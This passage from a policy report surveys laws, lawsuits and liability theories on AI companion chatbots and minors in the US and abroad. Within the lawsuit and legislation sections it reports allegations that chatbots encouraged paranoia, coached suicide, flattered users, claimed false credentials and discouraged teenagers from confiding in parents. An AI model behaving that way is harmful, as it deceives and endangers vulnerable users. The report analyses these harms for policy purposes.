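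From July 2027, companies must also tell the state each year how many crisis referrals they made. The figure is a raw count, so a company with more referrals may be better at detecting crises or may have more users.

### Adam's Law

SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, goes much further. The bill, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, passed the state senate 39 to 0 and the assembly 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*.

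The enacted text, reproduced by CalMatters (2026), uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, so the same uncertainty applies. Most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027. It also deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors and does not appear to delay that deletion. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, so SB 243's break-reminder requirement may lapse six months before the new limits begin.

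A company can get a user's age bracket from their device or app store, or it can skip the check and give everyone the protections for children. By default, children can chat for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day, with push notifications and long-term memory switched off. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. The law still lets companies remember what they need to keep a child safe, and leave memory on for 16- and 17-year-olds if they have controls to stop it from reinforcing risky conversations.

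The time limits would rarely affect a typical teenager, since OpenAI reports average use of under 15 minutes a day. They would affect the heaviest users, who may be most at risk. But the daily cap applies to each company separately, so a teenager who has used up two hours on ChatGPT could switch to Gemini.

When a company finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm by a child using its chatbot, it will have to either notify a linked parent or give the child a way to connect directly to a crisis helpline. This is narrower than the duty CalMatters reported, which was to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The duty to notify a parent applies only if doing so does not risk serious harm to the child. OpenAI's and Meta's announcements lacked this check for danger at home. However, once a company knows that a child has seriously harmed themselves, it must notify a parent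 if practicable, with no exception for a dangerous home.

Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, a company must assess the risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them. For psychological harm, the test is whether severe harm to "a reasonable child" is foreseeable. This could leave out some of the most vulnerable children, because a typical 15-year-old might laugh off a reply that would deepen the delusions of one with early psychosis. The "reasonable child" limit does not apply to physical harm, which would include suicide.

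Companies must also take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of behaviour, including simulated romance, claims to be conscious, disproportionate flattery and discouraging a child from confiding in an adult. One bad reply would not necessarily break this rule, which seems sensible because the technology can't get every reply right.

Independent auditors must check compliance every two years, starting by 2029 for existing products. Until 2032, companies with annual revenue under $500 million are exempt from the audits. Revenue is a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford an audit, but it poorly predicts whether its products need one. Character.AI's revenue, for example, is far below the limit, yet its characters were among the worst performers in the tests by Liao and colleagues.

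Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. The maximum penalty grows with the number of children affected, so a negligent violation affecting 10,000 children could bring a penalty of up to $50 million. Families can sue for actual damages, but emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress.

### New York's ban on unsafe features

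New York's first chatbot law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. WSHU (2025) reported that the law requires companies that offer AI companions to look for signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to a crisis centre. Every three hours, the companies must also remind users of any age that they are not talking to a human.

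The law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026 is much more ambitious. From 1 January 2027, it prohibits a dozen "unsafe" features when a companion chatbot talks to someone under 18. A chatbot may not suggest that it is a real person with emotions, opinions or an actual relationship with the child (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The law also bans flattery, sexual material and encouragement to keep secrets.

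Companies must offer several ways to check age, at least one of which does not require a government document, and must delete the age data afterwards. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that the state attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told both reporters that several of the categories are broad or undefined. If a chatbot tells a 12-year-old that her poem is wonderful, that could be encouragement or banned flattery. California's rule gives courts more guidance because it covers only praise out of proportion to the context.

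The Business Council of New York State objected that the bill would effectively ban minors from increasingly essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigned for the bill, said more than 300 mental health practitioners in the state supported it.

Regulating what chatbots remember is harder. Hochul said that chatbots would no longer be allowed to keep sensitive information about a minor's health. The bill as introduced in January (New York State Senate, 2026) would have stopped a chatbot from using anything a minor had disclosed about their health more than 12 hours earlier. Such a rule protects privacy, but it could also prevent a company from using safety summaries to connect warning signs across conversations.

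### What other states have done

By JCOTS' count, about 100 chatbot bills appeared in 34 states in 2026, and 16 had become law by the end of July. Most are very similar to SB 243. States including Connecticut, Colorado, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Oregon and Washington modelled proposals on it. These proposals include disclosures, crisis protocols and usually some extra protection for minors.

A smaller group of laws concerns therapy. Illinois prohibits unlicensed AI therapy chatbots, as MLex reported, and Nevada and Utah regulate the use of chatbots for mental health, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. MLex also noted that none of the 2025 chatbot laws required risk assessments or audits, so SB 1119 departs from them.

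One of two bills that Virginia considered in 2026 would have required companies to try to notify emergency services within 24 hours if a user showed signs of a mental health crisis. If a million Virginians used a chatbot each week, the first classifier described earlier would flag about 11,000 of them, nearly nine in ten wrongly. The 24-hour deadline is also far too long if someone is about to act.

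Enforcement may be the weakest part of all these laws. JCOTS warns that attorneys general are often short of staff and money, and that states without a technical agency have no one to clarify vague terms such as "reasonable efforts".

### How companies have shaped definitions and exemptions

Companies have been most successful at changing which products a law covers. Several advocacy groups withdrew their support for SB 243 after lawmakers accepted changes that industry representatives wanted, including exemptions for smart speakers and video games.

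Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found a broader exemption in a group of very similar state bills. All but Georgia's excluded chatbots built into another service, which could exempt Meta's assistant in its social networks or Google's in its other products. This exemption makes little sense for safety, because a lonely teenager can confide in a chatbot inside Instagram as easily as in a separate app. The bills also limited when victims could sue. McQue's *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (September 2026) reported that Google was helping to write such laws while pushing for loopholes.

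In 2025, Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, AB 1064, which would have restricted minors' access to chatbots that simulate a humanlike relationship. Newsday reported the industry's argument that the bill was broad enough to take away AI tutors and other useful tools. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, blamed the industry's lobbying for its defeat. Her office's statement, *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025), pointed out that OpenAI announced its plans for erotica less than a day after the veto.

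In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their rival ballot measures on children and AI into one (Common Sense Media, 2026). OpenAI later supported California's SB 1119. In *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, O'Leary (2026) praised the bill for preserving responsible uses of memory, which she said helps ChatGPT recognise worrying patterns. The bill's opponents in July included the trade group TechNet and a coalition led by the state's chamber of commerce, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026).

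Late amendments to SB 1119 let families sue in fewer situations. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* reported that Altman had tried to speak to the governor that week, but that it was unclear whether he had any role in the changes. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two had spoken directly.

OpenAI has an interest in a law that resembles ChatGPT for Teens, since its rivals would have to change their products to match. But SB 1119 does more than write OpenAI's product into law, because its default time limits go further than the break reminders and optional Quiet Hours that OpenAI had announced in August.

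### The federal position at the end of 2026

No federal law specifically requires companies to test chatbots for child safety, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026) points out. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can still act against unfair or deceptive practices. In September 2025 it ordered several companies, including Alphabet, Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, to explain how they test companion chatbots and protect children. Such an inquiry gathers information but sets no safety standard.

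Proposals in Congress vary widely. The GUARD Act would ban minors from AI companions and require age verification. The Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act would only require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, give minors crisis resources and remind them to take a break after three hours. The SAFE BOTs Act has similar requirements and no ban, and would also order a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health.

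A Senate committee advanced the GUARD Act in May 2026, and the House passed the KIDS Act on 30 June, according to the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner. Any bill that has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

Legislators are also arguing about whether federal law should override state law. The SAFE BOTs Act would block states from legislating on the same matters. If Congress passed a weak law with a clause like that, children in California could lose a two-hour daily limit and get a three-hour reminder instead.

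President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 to discourage state AI laws, with an exception for child safety. JCOTS says this led several states to focus on minors. Adults in crisis have therefore received less protection, partly for reasons unrelated to their needs.

### Rules in Europe, Australia and China

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to make sure people know they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious. Since February 2025 it has also banned systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. That ban addresses vulnerable users more directly than most American laws do, but regulators can apply it to a flattering chatbot only if they can show both exploitation and likely harm.

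Britain's Online Safety Act covers chatbots that search the web or let users share what they make with others. It is much less suited to private conversations with a chatbot. The British government announced in February 2026 that it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. For users at risk, those duties would cover encouraging suicide, which is a crime in Britain, but not flattery or emotional dependence.

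Australia relies on industry codes that its online safety regulator can enforce with fines. Codes registered in September 2025 require companies whose chatbots can produce sexual or self-harm material to keep it from minors, with age checks where necessary.

China's rules on humanlike AI are the most interventionist. The December 2025 draft required companies to have a human take over the conversation and to notify a guardian or emergency contact when a user explicitly mentioned suicide. It also required a safety assessment when a service reached a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. These thresholds are far lower than the Digital Services Act's 45 million, so the assessment requirement would cover many small companion apps.

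### The states' consumer protection suits

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia separately sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, which generally prohibit deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. Under the federal test, which many states follow, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits.

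The states suing OpenAI allege that ChatGPT encouraged paranoia, gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to kill themselves. They say these harms were foreseeable and that OpenAI misled the public into thinking it had tested ChatGPT adequately, according to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from telling their parents what they had told the chatbot.

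Florida had sued OpenAI and Altman in June on the narrower theory that the company promoted ChatGPT in a way that led ordinary people to believe it had clinical expertise. Pennsylvania used its medical licensing law against Character.AI in May because one of the site's characters presented itself as a "Doctor of Psychiatry". That claim may be the easiest to prove, since the state only has to show that the character claimed to be a psychiatrist and had no licence.

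OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It also said that users under 18 need a parent's permission and that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information or practical tasks (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). It said it wanted policies that apply to the whole industry. The eight states' allegations may all date from before ChatGPT for Teens, although the states doubt that the new version is any safer.

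The figures on typical use are relevant to whether ChatGPT's benefits outweigh its harms, but they are not a defense to a claim about the rare user in crisis. OpenAI's public admissions could help either side. In August 2025 the company acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. This makes it harder for plaintiffs to argue that OpenAI hid the problem after that, but easier to argue that it could foresee the harm.

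### How product liability differs

Suppose an update stops a chatbot from asking suicidal teenagers whether they are safe, and a boy who uses it dies. In a product liability case, his family would have to show that the product was defective and that the defect was a substantial factor in his death, but they might win even if the company had never advertised the chatbot's safety. In a consumer protection case, the state could instead show that the company kept telling parents the chatbot checked on their children when it knew this was no longer true. The state might win this case even if the boy would have died anyway.

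California courts can find a design defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. The family does not have to prove that the company was careless. But product liability law developed around physical goods, and courts have usually refused to treat the ideas in a book as a product. Families therefore tend to challenge design choices, such as memory or a flattering personality, instead of the opinions a chatbot expressed.

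Legislatures can make such cases easier to win. New York's bill, as introduced in January, would have let injured people sue. If someone had harmed themselves after a chatbot encouraged it, the court would have presumed that the chatbot contributed unless the company proved otherwise. The family would no longer have had the burden of proving what would have happened without the chatbot, which is the hardest question in these cases. That burden would have fallen on the company. For the law that Hochul signed, Levy and LaCasse describe only enforcement by the attorney general.

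The European Union's new product liability directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software and medically recognised psychological harm. It also lets courts presume a defect or causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

### Whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech. Companies can argue that a chatbot's replies are expression, and that users have a right to receive them even if a machine cannot have rights. Opponents answer that nobody at the company chose the words, and that the government can regulate how a product works without banning an idea.

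The best-known ruling came in May 2025, in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI. Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, declined to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She let most of the case go ahead, including product liability claims about the app's design, but accepted that the company could raise its users' right to receive speech. The case settled in January 2026 before a higher court could review her decision, which other judges do not have to follow.

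Two Supreme Court decisions suggest that courts will uphold some types of duty more readily than others. In 2011 the court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children, because games are protected speech and the state could not justify the restriction. In 2025 it upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic sites to check visitors' ages. Requiring a chatbot to disclose that it is software therefore looks fairly safe, as does keeping sexual material from minors. New York's limits on chatbots expressing opinions or flattering a child look more vulnerable, because a court has to examine what the chatbot wrote to decide whether it broke them.

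Age checks may also face a challenge. California's system gives apps a user's age bracket without requiring photo ID, parental consent or biometric data, an approach that won the support of Meta and Google, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Brace for Regulatory Impact as CA Passes New AI Laws*. The same article names Section 230, a federal law that limits platforms' liability for what other people post, as another possible obstacle to the state's laws. Section 230 is a poor fit for a reply that a company's own model wrote, though Character.AI could have pointed out that its users wrote many of the characters.

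### A general duty of care or specific rules

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to impose one on chatbot companies to protect minors, and to require safety tests with public results. It argues that companies can quietly abandon voluntary promises, and that teenagers may move to whichever chatbot has the fewest safeguards. It also claims that such a duty would probably have led OpenAI to find and fix the missing crisis referrals in ChatGPT for Teens before release. That is possible, but OpenAI already tested for such problems, so a legal duty would have helped only if it had led to better tests.

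A general duty's main advantage is that it covers dangers nobody has listed. A company could comply with every rule in SB 243 while its chatbot spent three hours convincing a man that his neighbours were spying on him, as long as the chatbot was clearly artificial and the man never mentioned suicide. Specific rules also go out of date. A limit on session length would do little about a chatbot that could act for a teenager while she was asleep.

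The case for specific rules is that companies know what to do and regulators can check whether they did it. Under a general duty, a jury decides what was reasonable after someone has died, when the danger looks more obvious than it did before. A cautious company might respond by blocking its chatbot from discussing suicide at all, which could hurt the people it turns away. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* warns that some proposals for new liability are likely to create new problems.

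A general duty also has a feature that fixed rules lack, which is that it can grow with a product's reach. American courts sometimes describe carelessness with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

cost of precaution < probability of harm × size of harm

The safeguard described earlier costs $10 million a year and prevents one severe failure a year for every million users. If a court valued the harm from each failure at $5 million, a firm with a million users would not be negligent to leave the safeguard out, but a firm with a billion would find the omission very hard to defend. No legislature would have to choose a threshold, but the formula needs an estimate of how much harm the safeguard prevents, the number companies and courts know least about.

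An earlier version of SB 1119 included a general duty to ensure that a chatbot did not pose an unreasonable risk to minors, and let families seek punitive damages. The legislature removed both provisions before passing the bill. The enacted law still requires companies to take reasonable steps against the risks they identify, but a company that looks less carefully will have fewer risks it must reduce. A better law would keep the specific rules as a minimum and add a duty to deal with serious dangers that the company knew about or should have found.
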